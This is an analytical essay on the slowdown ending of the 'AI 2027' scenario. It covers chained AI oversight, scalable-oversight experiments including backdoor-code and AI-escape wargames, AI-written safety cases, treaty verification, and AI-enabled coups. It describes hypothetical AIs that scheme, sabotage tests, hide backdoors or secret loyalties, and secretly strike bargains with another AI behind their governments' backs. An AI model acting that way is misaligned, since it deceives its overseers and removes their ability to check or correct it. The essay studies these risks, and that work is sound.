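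In the slowdown ending, the team does retry a lot. Kokotajlo and Lifland say it trains many misaligned models on the way to Safer-2, notices the problems by reading the models' thoughts, and adjusts the training. The example leaves out that some of those adjustments would truly improve the methods. The team might also learn why methods fail and start with better candidates. If 20 of the 100 methods worked, a passing method would have a 71% chance of working even with the original 10% check.

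Choosing among methods also puts much less pressure on the model's thoughts to look good than training on them directly. Picking one method out of 100 uses at most log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of information about which thoughts looked good, and picking one out of a million uses at most about 20. Direct training adjusts the model repeatedly in response to its thoughts, so it can teach the model far more about what the overseers want to see. Harms's objection is therefore strongest if OpenBrain's AIs test huge numbers of variations and the team keeps the best-looking result, and weaker if the team tries a few dozen methods that it understands well.

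Harms also wonders why OpenBrain doesn't put more emphasis on corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets its developers correct it or shut it down. In the race ending, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, which Harms considers a form of corrigibility. A corrigible Safer-2 would be especially useful in a chain of models because it would help OpenBrain fix mistakes in Safer-2's training. The team would still have to check that Safer-2 was corrigible and not just good at seeming corrigible.

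### Handing the checking to Safer-2

For Safer-3, OpenBrain returns to an advanced architecture similar to Agent-4's. It therefore gives up readable reasoning in its best model about four months after restoring it. Humans can't follow Safer-3's thoughts, but Safer-2 is supposed to be able to.

OpenBrain has tried something like this before, when Agent-3 was supposed to oversee Agent-4 and couldn't understand its neuralese. Judging by the multipliers, the gap between those two models was about the same size as the gap between Safer-2 and Safer-3. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 25 in August to 70 with Agent-4 in October, a factor of 2.8. Safer-2 roughly matches that version of Agent-4, and Safer-3 reaches 200, a factor of about 2.9. The multiplier is only a rough measure of how hard one model is for another to understand, but it gives no reason to think Safer-2's task is easier than Agent-3's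 was.

There are other reasons to expect Safer-2 to do better. It has access to Agent-4's interpretability research, and if it is aligned, it will care about giving humans an accurate picture of its successor, which Agent-3 didn't think carefully about. Kokotajlo and Lifland also point out that Agent-4 could explore designs for its successor with copies of itself inside. Safer-2 could do the same, which might help it pass on good goals.

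All of this depends on Safer-2 being aligned. If it isn't, humans may struggle to notice what it is doing. In the race ending, Agent-4 researches how to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. It does most of this work in plain sight, because the work closely resembles research on how to make Agent-5 follow the Spec. A misaligned Safer-2 could also appear to be doing ordinary alignment work, and an error in step 3 could then carry through to every later model.

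The evidence about Safer-2 also comes from conditions that don't apply to Safer-3. Humans could read Safer-2's thoughts throughout its training, and it may have known that. If it behaved well partly because it knew, a successor with the same goals might behave differently if humans couldn't read its thoughts.

The humans are also losing their ability to judge the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a multiplier above about 25 requires an AI to be substantially better than the best humans at choosing experiments and learning from them. Safer-1's multiplier is 20, just below that level. From Safer-2 onward, the team has to evaluate research decisions that are better than any its members could have made.

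### Experiments with weaker overseers

"Scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising AIs that are more capable than their overseers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied it by having language models play four games against each other, in which an overseer tried to stop or expose an adversary that was usually more capable.

They measured ability with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. For general ability, they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They also gave each model separate scores for how well it played as an overseer and as an adversary. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the adversary was 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability:

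| Game | What the overseer does | What the adversary does | Oversight succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find a hidden killer | Poses as a villager | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge reads a debate and picks the correct side | Two debaters defend opposite answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for a hidden flaw in a program | Adds a flaw that ordinary tests don't reveal | 10.0% |
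| Wargames | Tries to keep a fictional AI from escaping | Plays the AI, gains trust and tries to escape | 9.4% |

The debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a random player in the other games almost never wins. All of these results also use the best number of intermediate overseers, and they get worse as the gap grows.

More encouragingly, greater general ability helped overseers more than it helped adversaries in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. On one set of debate questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters scored about the same as weaker ones. On another set, neither side improved much. If real oversight resembles these three games, OpenBrain would benefit from making its overseers more capable, as long as the models they oversee don't get too far ahead.

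Backdoor Code gave the opposite result, and it is probably the game closest to OpenBrain's situation, since Safer-2 has to check research and code from a more capable model. But more capable adversaries did better because they more often wrote a flaw that worked, not because they hid their flaws better. Once almost all of an adversary's flaws work, further gains in ability might not help it much in this game. Real attacks, though, can be spread across many files and are much harder to find than the ones in the experiment.

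The numbers are a poor guide to the odds for Safer-3. Engels and colleagues told the adversaries to deceive, and a model that schemes for its own reasons could behave differently. They also tested only one overseer against one adversary at a time, then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do. Still, the experiments do not support the idea that a weaker AI can reliably oversee a much stronger one.

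### When a longer chain helps

OpenBrain goes from Safer-1 to Safer-4 in several steps because a model should be easier to oversee when the gap between it and its overseer is smaller. But every step has to succeed. At a 90% chance of success per step, three independent steps would all succeed about 73% of the time.

In Engels and colleagues' formula, an overseer with a score of G beats an adversary with a score of H with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H−G)/400)). Multiplying the probabilities for all the steps gives the chance that the whole chain works.

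Suppose the final model is 600 points more capable than the first overseer, and that each point of general ability is worth one point in the oversight game for both sides. The best number of steps depends on how well an overseer does against an equally capable adversary:

| Steps | Overseer beats an equal 10 times out of 11 | Overseer beats an equal half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% | 3.1% |
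| 2 | 41% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 44% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 43% | 0.8% |

Three steps are best when the overseer has a strong advantage, but without one, extra steps only add chances to fail. OpenBrain's strategy therefore depends on giving its overseers large advantages over the models they check, such as access to the models' internal activity, control over their training and the ability to question separate copies. Even an overseer that beats an equal 10 times out of 11 succeeds less than half the time across this gap. To have a 90% chance of success in three steps, it would have to beat an equal about 99% of the time.

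The calculation also assumes that each step is independent. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned Safer-2 might help Safer-3 pass its checks, so a failure at one step would make later failures more likely. But an aligned Safer-2 might build a successor that doesn't try to deceive anyone, which would make oversight much easier than in a game where the adversary always tries to win.

Step 5 has no planned end, so even a small risk from each new model can add up. If every new model had a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, humans would have less than a 50% chance of remaining in control after 14 models. But OpenBrain expects each model to be more aligned than the last. If the risk started at 5% and halved each time, the chance of remaining in control would never fall below about 90%. The strategy can work over the long run only if the risk falls quickly enough, and the story describes no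 way for humans to measure whether it does.

### AI research at OpenAI in 2026

AI companies already use their models to speed up research. OpenAI described how it does this in a September 2026 post. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned about the dangers of faster progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

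OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* said the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The term means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities.

This is a long way from Safer-1, which does most of the intellectual work in its project. It also provides little evidence about alignment research in particular. A system can be very useful for running experiments that humans designed and still be unable to judge which alignment method to trust. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for a slowdown, which suggests that he doesn't expect faster research alone to solve the safety problem.

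### The safety case for Safer-4

Safer-3 designs Safer-4 after OpenBrain's researchers accept a safety case for Safer-3. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. For example, the team might argue that its tests would catch a scheming model, that Safer-3 passed those tests, and that Safer-3 is therefore probably not scheming. This argument is weak if the team has little evidence that the tests would catch a scheming model.

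By April, that claim is very hard for humans to check. Almost half a million AI researchers are working at 40 times human speed, so in one day they do as much thinking as one person would in roughly 55,000 years. *AI 2027* acknowledges that AIs wrote most of Safer-4's safety case and most of its tests. The safety case appears to hold up and the tests seem able to catch a schemer, but the researchers disagree about whether the AIs are really aligned.

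The argument could easily become circular, because the team trusts Safer-4 on the basis of tests written by AIs that it also trusts. If Safer-3 were misaligned, it could write a convincing safety case with a flaw that humans wouldn't find, as Agent-5 does in the race ending. In that ending, a sceptic objects that AIs wrote the safety cases, that these are not proofs and that some assumptions look wrong. A colleague replies that of course they aren't proofs and that the sceptic is "grasping at straws", and the sceptic loses the argument because nothing bad has happened so far.

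The team's approval of a safety case is weaker evidence of alignment if the team would often approve one for a misaligned model. Suppose the team starts out 80% confident that Safer-4 is aligned, and would approve the safety case for an aligned model 95% of the time. If it would also approve 60% of the cases for misaligned models, its approval should raise its confidence to only 86%. If it would approve just 10% of those cases, its confidence should rise to 97%.

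OpenBrain could estimate this rate by planting flaws in safety cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could also ask Safer-2, whose thoughts humans can still read, to look for problems. These checks would probably make the reviewers look better than they are, because a flaw that humans or Safer-2 can invent tends to be easier to find than one a superintelligence has hidden. But if the reviewers missed many of the easier flaws, OpenBrain would know not to rely on their approval.

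Kokotajlo and Lifland say that Safer-3 still worries about unknown problems that could lead humans to lose control of its successors, and thinks it could reduce the risk if it had more freedom to proceed cautiously. OpenBrain should take this advice seriously if Safer-3 is aligned, and shouldn't let it design Safer-4 at all if it isn't.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since described a much slower approach in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox explain that in this scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion and spend a cautious decade solving alignment, among other things. That decade is about 40 times as long as OpenBrain takes to get from Safer-1 to Safer-2. In the slowdown ending, some of OpenBrain's researchers beg for more time before moving beyond Safer-4, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain keeps going.

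## Holding off China, then making a deal

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain slows down alone, without any agreement between the United States and China, and loses its lead by December 2027. Diplomats from the two countries discuss a deal that month but achieve nothing, and in February 2028 the President decides to try to beat China outright. Peace comes only in July 2028, after two AIs strike a secret bargain and persuade both governments to sign a public treaty.

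### How OpenBrain regains its lead

OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent when the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain then spends October training a model weaker than the one it had in September, and by December the two companies have AIs of similar ability.

The President protects OpenBrain by giving it more computing power. He uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to close five American competitors' AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This changes who holds the world's computing power for AI:

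| Holder | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBrain | 20% | 50% |
| Everyone else in the United States | 50% | 20% |
| DeepCent | About 10% | About 10% |
| Everyone else, including other Chinese users | About 20% | About 20% |

*AI 2027* says that OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, which puts DeepCent's share of the world total at 10%. Other figures in the scenario roughly agree. China has about 12% of the world total in mid-2026, and DeepCent later uses about three-quarters of China's computing power, which would be 9% of the total. Before the consolidation, OpenBrain had only twice as much as DeepCent.

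The plan needs very cooperative competitors. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the five companies don't sue and that they accept token payments for their computing power. In return, their leaders and much of their staff join OpenBrain. They warn in another note that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted.

Computing power also matters more than it did in 2025, when Chinese researchers could make up for a shortage of chips with clever ideas, as DeepSeek did with its V3 model. By December 2027, AIs do all of the research in both countries, so the company with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

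The United States also slows DeepCent with cyberattacks, by about 25% in December and 40% in February. Much of this loss is indirect. For example, DeepCent has to test its datasets repeatedly in case someone has poisoned them. Its main site is very secure, so the most promising targets are incoming chips, the few people who work there and the power supply. China attacks OpenBrain too, but does less damage.

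By February, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. At those rates, DeepCent needs 40 days to do what OpenBrain does in 30. *AI 2027* doesn't specify whether the 150 already includes the 40% loss from cyberattacks. If it doesn't, DeepCent's real multiplier is 90, and the same work takes it 67 days.

Either way, the advantage is too small to give OpenBrain much time for caution. The extra chips and the cyberattacks make up for only one slowdown.

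### Why the human negotiations fail

The consolidation protects OpenBrain's lead, but it also makes war more likely. China fears that OpenBrain's extra computing power will give America a lead China can never close. It wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses.

In December, diplomats debate five options:

- do nothing
- go to war
- pause AI development
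- merge the two countries' research into one international project
- create an international agency to monitor alignment and dangerous uses, as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material

The two governments end up doing nothing, because neither wants to look as if it is giving in and neither believes that technology can guarantee the other's honesty. The United States then tightens its export controls and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant devices, including location trackers.

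A deal in December would have helped both sides. OpenBrain and DeepCent are equally advanced, OpenBrain knows that Safer-1 is misaligned, and DeepCent suspects the same of its own model. But the United States has five times as much computing power as China and can expect to pull ahead, so it has less reason to accept a pause.

In February, Safer-3 tells American leaders that they can hold back and let China overtake them, race hard enough to defeat China, or compromise so that each side gets most of what it wants. It warns that racing could provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one. The President still chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose", which Kokotajlo and Lifland take from the investor Marc Andreessen. He hopes that China won't fight, and that if it does, the two countries can make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

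The US and China hold another summit in June, with AIs advising both delegations. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. The American diplomats say they could prove it if China gave them access to the model's weights, but China suspects a trick. The Americans then propose tests that China could run itself. Older Chinese models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The talks stall when the Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it has effectively been running security in China's datacenters.

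The Americans are right, but they have no way to convince the Chinese. Once a government has let an AI take over its computer security, it can't easily test that AI in a way anyone should trust. China would have had a better chance of getting a reliable result in December, before DeepCent-2 existed.

### Four ways to check a treaty

*AI 2027* lists four main ways for each country to check that the other is keeping an agreement:

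| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies, hackers and satellites look for large training runs | A country can hide a run on a secret, well-guarded server |
| A halt to computing | Inspectors check that AI chips are switched off | Both countries give up a huge amount of computing power |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Devices attached to registered chips report what the chips are doing | Someone may tamper with the devices |
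| AI-powered lie detection | Officials answer questions about whether their country is cheating | Existing lie detectors work badly, and politicians don't want better ones |

A halt is the most reliable method because inspectors don't need to understand what a chip is computing if it isn't allowed to compute anything. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are much less disruptive because they let countries keep using their chips, but they have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work.

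In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a treaty modeled on earlier arms control agreements. Under it, an international body would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict some research. He acknowledged that compliance would be difficult to verify, particularly because harmless and dangerous AI can be hard to tell apart.

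In the scenario, the proposed device sits in a secure box with the chip and checks that the chip follows the agreed rules. Each country would help design the devices, supervise their installation in the other country and send inspectors to look for tampering. The AIs are confident that this could work. But in December 2027 those AIs are Safer-1, which is misaligned, and DeepCent-1, which probably is too, so each government would have to trust a device that two untrustworthy AIs had helped design.

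Events in 2026 suggest the technology still needs a lot of work. The AI workers who signed the July letter on pacing AI asked Washington to help develop the necessary tools, which implies they didn't think the existing ones were good enough. In October, outside reviewers found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring, even though the company fully controlled the system and wanted it to work. A treaty inspector would not have that control and could not count on the inspected party wanting the monitoring to work.

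Location trackers also wouldn't detect Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in other countries, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules in November 2026 to stop such rentals, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Inspectors would need to know who was using each chip and for what, as well as where it was.

Both countries would probably keep some chips hidden. *AI 2027* treats this as a small problem at first, because a secret site with 5% of the previous computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. Its figures for February 2028 suggest that the problem could be larger. OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent but makes progress only 1.3 times as fast, or 2.2 times as fast when the effect of the cyberattacks is included.

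If computing power accounts for that whole difference and has the same effect at every scale, research speed grows much more slowly than computing power. A site with 5% of the chips would work at 23% to 59% of full speed. This is a rough estimate, since the two companies also differ in other ways and a very small site might face additional limits. But if it is even partly right, inspectors would have to find nearly all the hidden chips for a pause to hold.

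### The bargain between Safer-4 and DeepCent-2

In July, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without telling the Chinese government. It might do this through euphemisms and hints in its public writing, which Safer-4 would understand and DeepCent-2 could deny. DeepCent-2 admits that it is completely misaligned and cares nothing for China. It wants to gather power, computing resources and certain kinds of information forever, and it asks what Safer-4 will offer for its help.

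Safer-4 replies that it is aligned with its American overseers. The two AIs then make a deal. America is stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth and lets Safer-4 do almost whatever it wants there. It will help replace China's government with one under American control in exchange for a few more percent of space.

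Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third one, Consensus-1, whose highest priority is to enforce the bargain. Later orders or retraining are not supposed to change that priority. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries are to replace their existing chips with them.

The humans need a reason to agree to this, so the AIs write a public peace treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want. The treaty's enforcement system also enforces the secret bargain. DeepCent-2 tells China only about the public treaty, while Safer-4 tells the White House everything. Both governments accept, and the American government does so knowing that China's AI has betrayed China. Around 2030, the AIs help bring down the Chinese Communist Party.

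Several things have to hold for humans to come out of this well:

- Safer-4 has to be aligned and report the negotiations truthfully. The White House can't check, because only Safer-4 can explain what DeepCent-2's hints mean.
- Consensus-1 has to contain the agreed terms and no hidden ones, even though two superintelligences designed it and humans can't fully follow their work.
- The terms have to be good ones. If humans later find a mistake, they can't retrain Consensus-1 to correct it.
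- The new chips have to be unable to run anything else, including a program that a superintelligence has written to get around the restriction.
- China's leaders must not discover the betrayal before the new chips are in place.
- Neither country can be tempted to attack during the replacement.

The first condition matters most, because the race ending also has a Consensus-1, which Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart design to serve themselves. In both endings, governments see two superintelligences recommend a peace treaty and a new AI to enforce it. The endings differ in whether the American AI is telling the truth, and by then humans have no independent way to check.

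China's failure to align DeepCent-2 also helps America. If DeepCent-2 had been loyal to the Chinese government, it would not have betrayed China, and Safer-4 would have needed an agreement that China's leaders could accept in full. That might have been possible, since the public treaty already satisfies both countries. But the later collapse of Communist rule depends on DeepCent-2's disloyalty.

The treaty's design solves part of the problem of hidden chips, because inspectors don't have to find every one. Once a large majority of chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to defeat the AIs that enforce the treaty in its own.

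Reaching that majority could take more than a year. The scenario cites a trend in which the world's supply of AI chips doubles each year. If every factory switched to the new chips in August 2028 and output followed that trend, the new chips would make up about 11% of the total after two months, half after a year and two-thirds after 19 months. *AI 2027* estimates that the replacement would take several months, which would require owners to switch off many of their old chips early or superintelligent managers to speed up production.

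Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest replacing the most important chips first, so that either side would soon have a lot to lose by breaking the treaty. The first months are still the most dangerous, because each country still has its old AIs and an unfinished arms build-up.

American leaders couldn't rely on advanced lie detectors to convince China that they were telling the truth about DeepCent-2. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that China wouldn't trust a detector that American AIs had built, and that DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged one built in China.

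### Whether two AIs could make such a deal

Gatlen, who published a long response to the scenario, doubts that two superintelligences could cooperate like this. This objection is to the race ending's agreement between Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI, but much of it also applies to the slowdown ending.

It accepts that the weaker AI, DeepCent's, would have something to bargain with, because it could encourage China to threaten American companies or bomb their datacenters. But the two AIs would struggle to make an agreement that both can rely on. If one is much more capable, the other can't be sure that their joint successor doesn't contain a trick. Gatlen compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't recognise a bad car won't pay the full price for a good one. The weaker AI might demand so much compensation for the risk that the stronger one would refuse.

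Combining the two AIs' values could be just as hard. A model's values are spread throughout its network, and nobody knows how to extract them and put them into another model. Working out how could also take long enough for human overseers to become suspicious.

Gatlen proposes a simpler agreement, in which chance decides which AI survives:

| Outcome | Chance if they fight | Chance under the lottery |
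| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| DeepCent's AI takes control | 10% | 20% |
| Both AIs are destroyed | 50% | None |

The 80–20 lottery doubles each AI's chance of winning, but another division could also be fair. The lottery removes a 50% chance that both are destroyed, and the AIs could share that gain equally, which would give Agent-5 a 65% chance and DeepCent's AI 35%. DeepCent's weaker AI would prefer these odds and Agent-5 would prefer 80–20, so they could still disagree about which to use. Each would also have a reason to exaggerate how much damage it could do, and someone would have to verify that the loser was deleted.

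The slowdown treaty avoids some of these problems. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 divide resources, so neither has to risk deletion. Consensus-1 only has to enforce a list of terms, which should be easier than combining two sets of values. The weakest part of the bargain is that DeepCent-2 still has to check the work of a more capable AI. The multipliers of 200 and 150 suggest it wasn't far behind in February, but the gap could have grown a lot by July.

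In his essay for MIRI, Max Harms is more optimistic about this step than about almost anything else in the slowdown ending. He thinks superintelligences in this position could probably design a joint successor that divided resources fairly, and that the United States and China could plausibly reach an AI treaty in 2028 with help from AI. He mainly doubts whether humans would reach that point.

### Whether a country that slows down gets overtaken

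Harms expects any country that goes back to an older model to lose its lead. OpenBrain does lose its lead, but only for about two months, because the United States can take computing power from other American companies. A country without extra computing power to draw on would stay behind.

He also thinks China could have caught up before the vote. With its research centralised and American companies still competing with each other, China might match or even pass the United States by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for its shortage of chips. OpenBrain would then have no lead to give up, and the committee's decision to slow down would be even harder.

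Harms expects that if both countries agreed to pause, both would continue some research in secret, and people who oppose the pause would take models to other countries and restart the work there. Restarting abroad is a serious concern because, by the scenario's own figures, the United States has 70% of the world's computing power and China has 12%, which leaves other countries with 18%, more than China has. Harms thinks only a worldwide moratorium would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

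The other American companies could cause trouble sooner. Both critics think these companies would trail OpenBrain by much less than the three to nine months in the scenario. Employees change jobs and talk to each other, companies publish results, and rivals can study any model that OpenBrain releases. The AI Futures Project itself observed at the start of 2026 that a few companies seemed to be competing for the lead.

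A rival one month behind would pass OpenBrain in November 2027 and be about two months ahead by January, when Safer-2 matches October's Agent-4. The President would have to close that rival's project within a few weeks of the committee's vote, before its leaders decided they could win. Gatlen doubts the President would do it, because Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have too much political influence. Offering their leaders a place in the combined project, as the President does in the story, might win over some of them, but a company that had just taken the lead would probably ask for much more.

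Gatlen also sees an inconsistency in the scenario. Scott Alexander has explained that it has only one leading American company because very fast progress turns a small lead into a large gap in ability. By that reasoning, DeepCent should fall far behind too, but it stays close. AI 2027 partly explains this by having China steal Agent-2 in February 2027 and put its best researchers into one project. An American rival would have neither advantage, though it could get chips much more easily.

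### The United States and China at the end of 2026

The best American and Chinese models were close in early 2026, at least in conversation. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that the two countries' top models had been trading places since early 2025. In March 2026, the leading American model was 2.7% ahead in the Chatbot Arena ratings.

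If the leading model had a rating of about 1,500, a 2.7% advantage would be about 40 Elo points, and people would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. The gap is very small, but it only measures which answers people like. OpenBrain and DeepCent compete on how quickly their models can do AI research, where a shortage of chips would hurt China more. Companies in both countries have released newer models since March.

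The United States still limits which chips China can buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the most advanced one it could buy with a licence was the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in developing chips, although he has an obvious interest in saying the American restrictions work. *AI 2027* assumed that Chinese chips would be about three years behind in mid-2026.

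Unlike in the story, the two governments began talking about AI well before either had a superhuman system. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they held their first dialogue during trade negotiations in September 2026. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

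The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either country would convince the other that a break-in by its AI agents wasn't a deliberate attack. This worry was realistic because OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems that summer. But ten days before the November round was due, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

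A hotline also relies on each country to report its own incidents. It can't show whether the other country is training a forbidden model, so it does little of what the four methods in *AI 2027* are meant to do. Bessent also expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That plan is more relevant to the story, because if America and China had agreed on tests before DeepCent-2 took over China's computer security, the argument at the June 2028 summit might have ended differently.

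Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and in starting any major military operation. He did not describe a way to verify this. Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) reported that Xi had asked for American help in keeping AI under human control, while Trump had rejected worldwide regulation. As in AI 2027, China had fewer chips and was keener on a joint approach.

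The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had led the first round. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

A treaty that limits AI development looks much further away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that AI arms control was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump's confidence in America's lead made the president more willing to talk. Axios reported in July that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now recommend a "verified slowdown" by America and China, which would take far more than talks.

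The relationship could also get worse quickly. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls, and analysts told CNA that China was ready to respond in kind to further restrictions. The two countries' tariff truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thought Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after his party lost both houses of Congress.

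## Who controls the AI once it obeys

An aligned AI follows orders, so the slowdown ending also depends on who gives them. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee gives the orders. It starts in October 2027 as a management body that decides whether one company should slow down. Within three years, it controls AIs that work throughout industry, government and the military.

### How the committee gains its power

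The committee grows in November 2027, when the President closes five competitors' AI projects and brings their leaders into OpenBrain. The committee then has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. These 10 to 20 people control half of the world's AI computing power.

The Spec is vague about whose orders come first, though it seems to put OpenBrain's leaders at the top. A few people in the new leadership fantasise about taking over the world, and others fear that a colleague will try. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the plotters to tell themselves that they are preventing something worse. For example, an executive might want to act before the President makes the AIs personally loyal to him, while the President might think that an unelected chief executive already has too much power.

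People at real AI companies have had similar fears. Kokotajlo and Lifland quote an email, made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned the two men against creating "a structure where you could become a dictator".

Nobody in the story acts on these fantasies in 2027. Some of the people who could do so have moral objections, while others worry that their allies or the AIs would betray them. A plotter would also have to deceive the alignment team while depending on it to stay alive. But better alignment weakens two of these deterrents, because a plotter who trusts the AIs to obey has less reason to fear betrayal and less need for the alignment team.

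### How a few people could seize power

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. AI could remove that obstacle. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three risk factors:

- Leaders could make an institution's AI workforce loyal to them alone. For example, a President could replace officials with AIs and no longer need the officials' consent.
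- AIs could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons development.

Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, thinks the people most likely to attempt such a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It warns that one could happen even in an established democracy. The Oversight Committee includes the head of state, who also commands the military, and the leaders of the country's main AI project.

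*AI 2027* describes how someone who controls AIs could use them to gain more power. If the Spec tells AIs to obey the chief executive, he could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. This would probably be legal, so training the AIs to follow the law might not stop them from helping. A politician with exclusive access could also use AI to plan campaigns and alliances, while giving rivals advice that seems helpful but is designed to fail.

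### What the safeguards block

In November 2027, the committee adopts rules that mainly protect its members from each other:

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full committee must approve changes to the Spec | One leader rewriting the Spec to take charge of the AIs | The committee writing its own power into the Spec |
| AIs must not help with unapproved changes to future AIs' goals | A leader ordering an AI to build a secretly loyal successor | Changes the committee approves, or that people make without an AI's help |
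| All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of model use | A member secretly getting advice on how to defeat the others | A plot that all the members join |
| Orders from the committee outrank orders from individual leaders | One leader overriding a joint decision | Harmful orders from the committee itself |

*AI 2027* doesn't specify whether the full committee's approval has to be unanimous. Suppose there are 20 members, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing to give the committee permanent power. The proposal would pass only 12% of the time if everyone had to agree, but almost always if a majority were enough. A purge would weaken a unanimity rule, because a committee reduced to three members would approve the same proposal 73% of the time.

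The logs are useful only if someone can read them. By February 2028, OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Safer-3 at 75 times human speed, so members have to rely on their AI assistants to find anything suspicious. If those assistants are OpenBrain models with the same secret loyalty, they could ignore the evidence. It would help to use an older model that the team had checked separately.

The logs also leave out consumer data, to protect privacy. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this safe because consumers can't yet use the most powerful models. But in May 2028, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 that is still superhuman. Unless the committee changes the rule, a member could then consult that version privately.

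Other safeguards could protect people outside the committee. *AI 2027* suggests training military AIs to stay out of a constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

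The slowdown ending makes this last recommendation hard to follow, because closing OpenBrain's competitors leaves the government dependent on one project. According to Axios, a July 2026 plan from the team behind AI 2027 would instead spread power across more companies and countries.

### Why readable reasoning makes a secret loyalty harder to hide

A secretly loyal AI pretends to serve everyone while it works for a small group. In *AI 2027*, executives and members of the security team could create one by hiding instructions in the Spec. The AI would pass this loyalty on to its successors, and the government and public would come to trust them. Once the AIs ran the military and much of the economy, the group could use them to take power.

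To favour the group without being noticed, the AI would have to work out what helps the group and how to hide that help. A monitor could catch this reasoning in a readable chain of thought, which is why, according to *AI 2027*, removing neuralese makes secret loyalties substantially harder to disguise. But a model might have a loyalty that stays inactive until it receives a particular signal, and its thoughts could look innocent until then.

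The protection also doesn't last long, because once Safer-3 arrives in February 2028, humans have to rely on Safer-2 to notice a hidden loyalty. At about the same time, the AIs become much more useful for seizing power, and the election is still nine months away.

### The 2028 election

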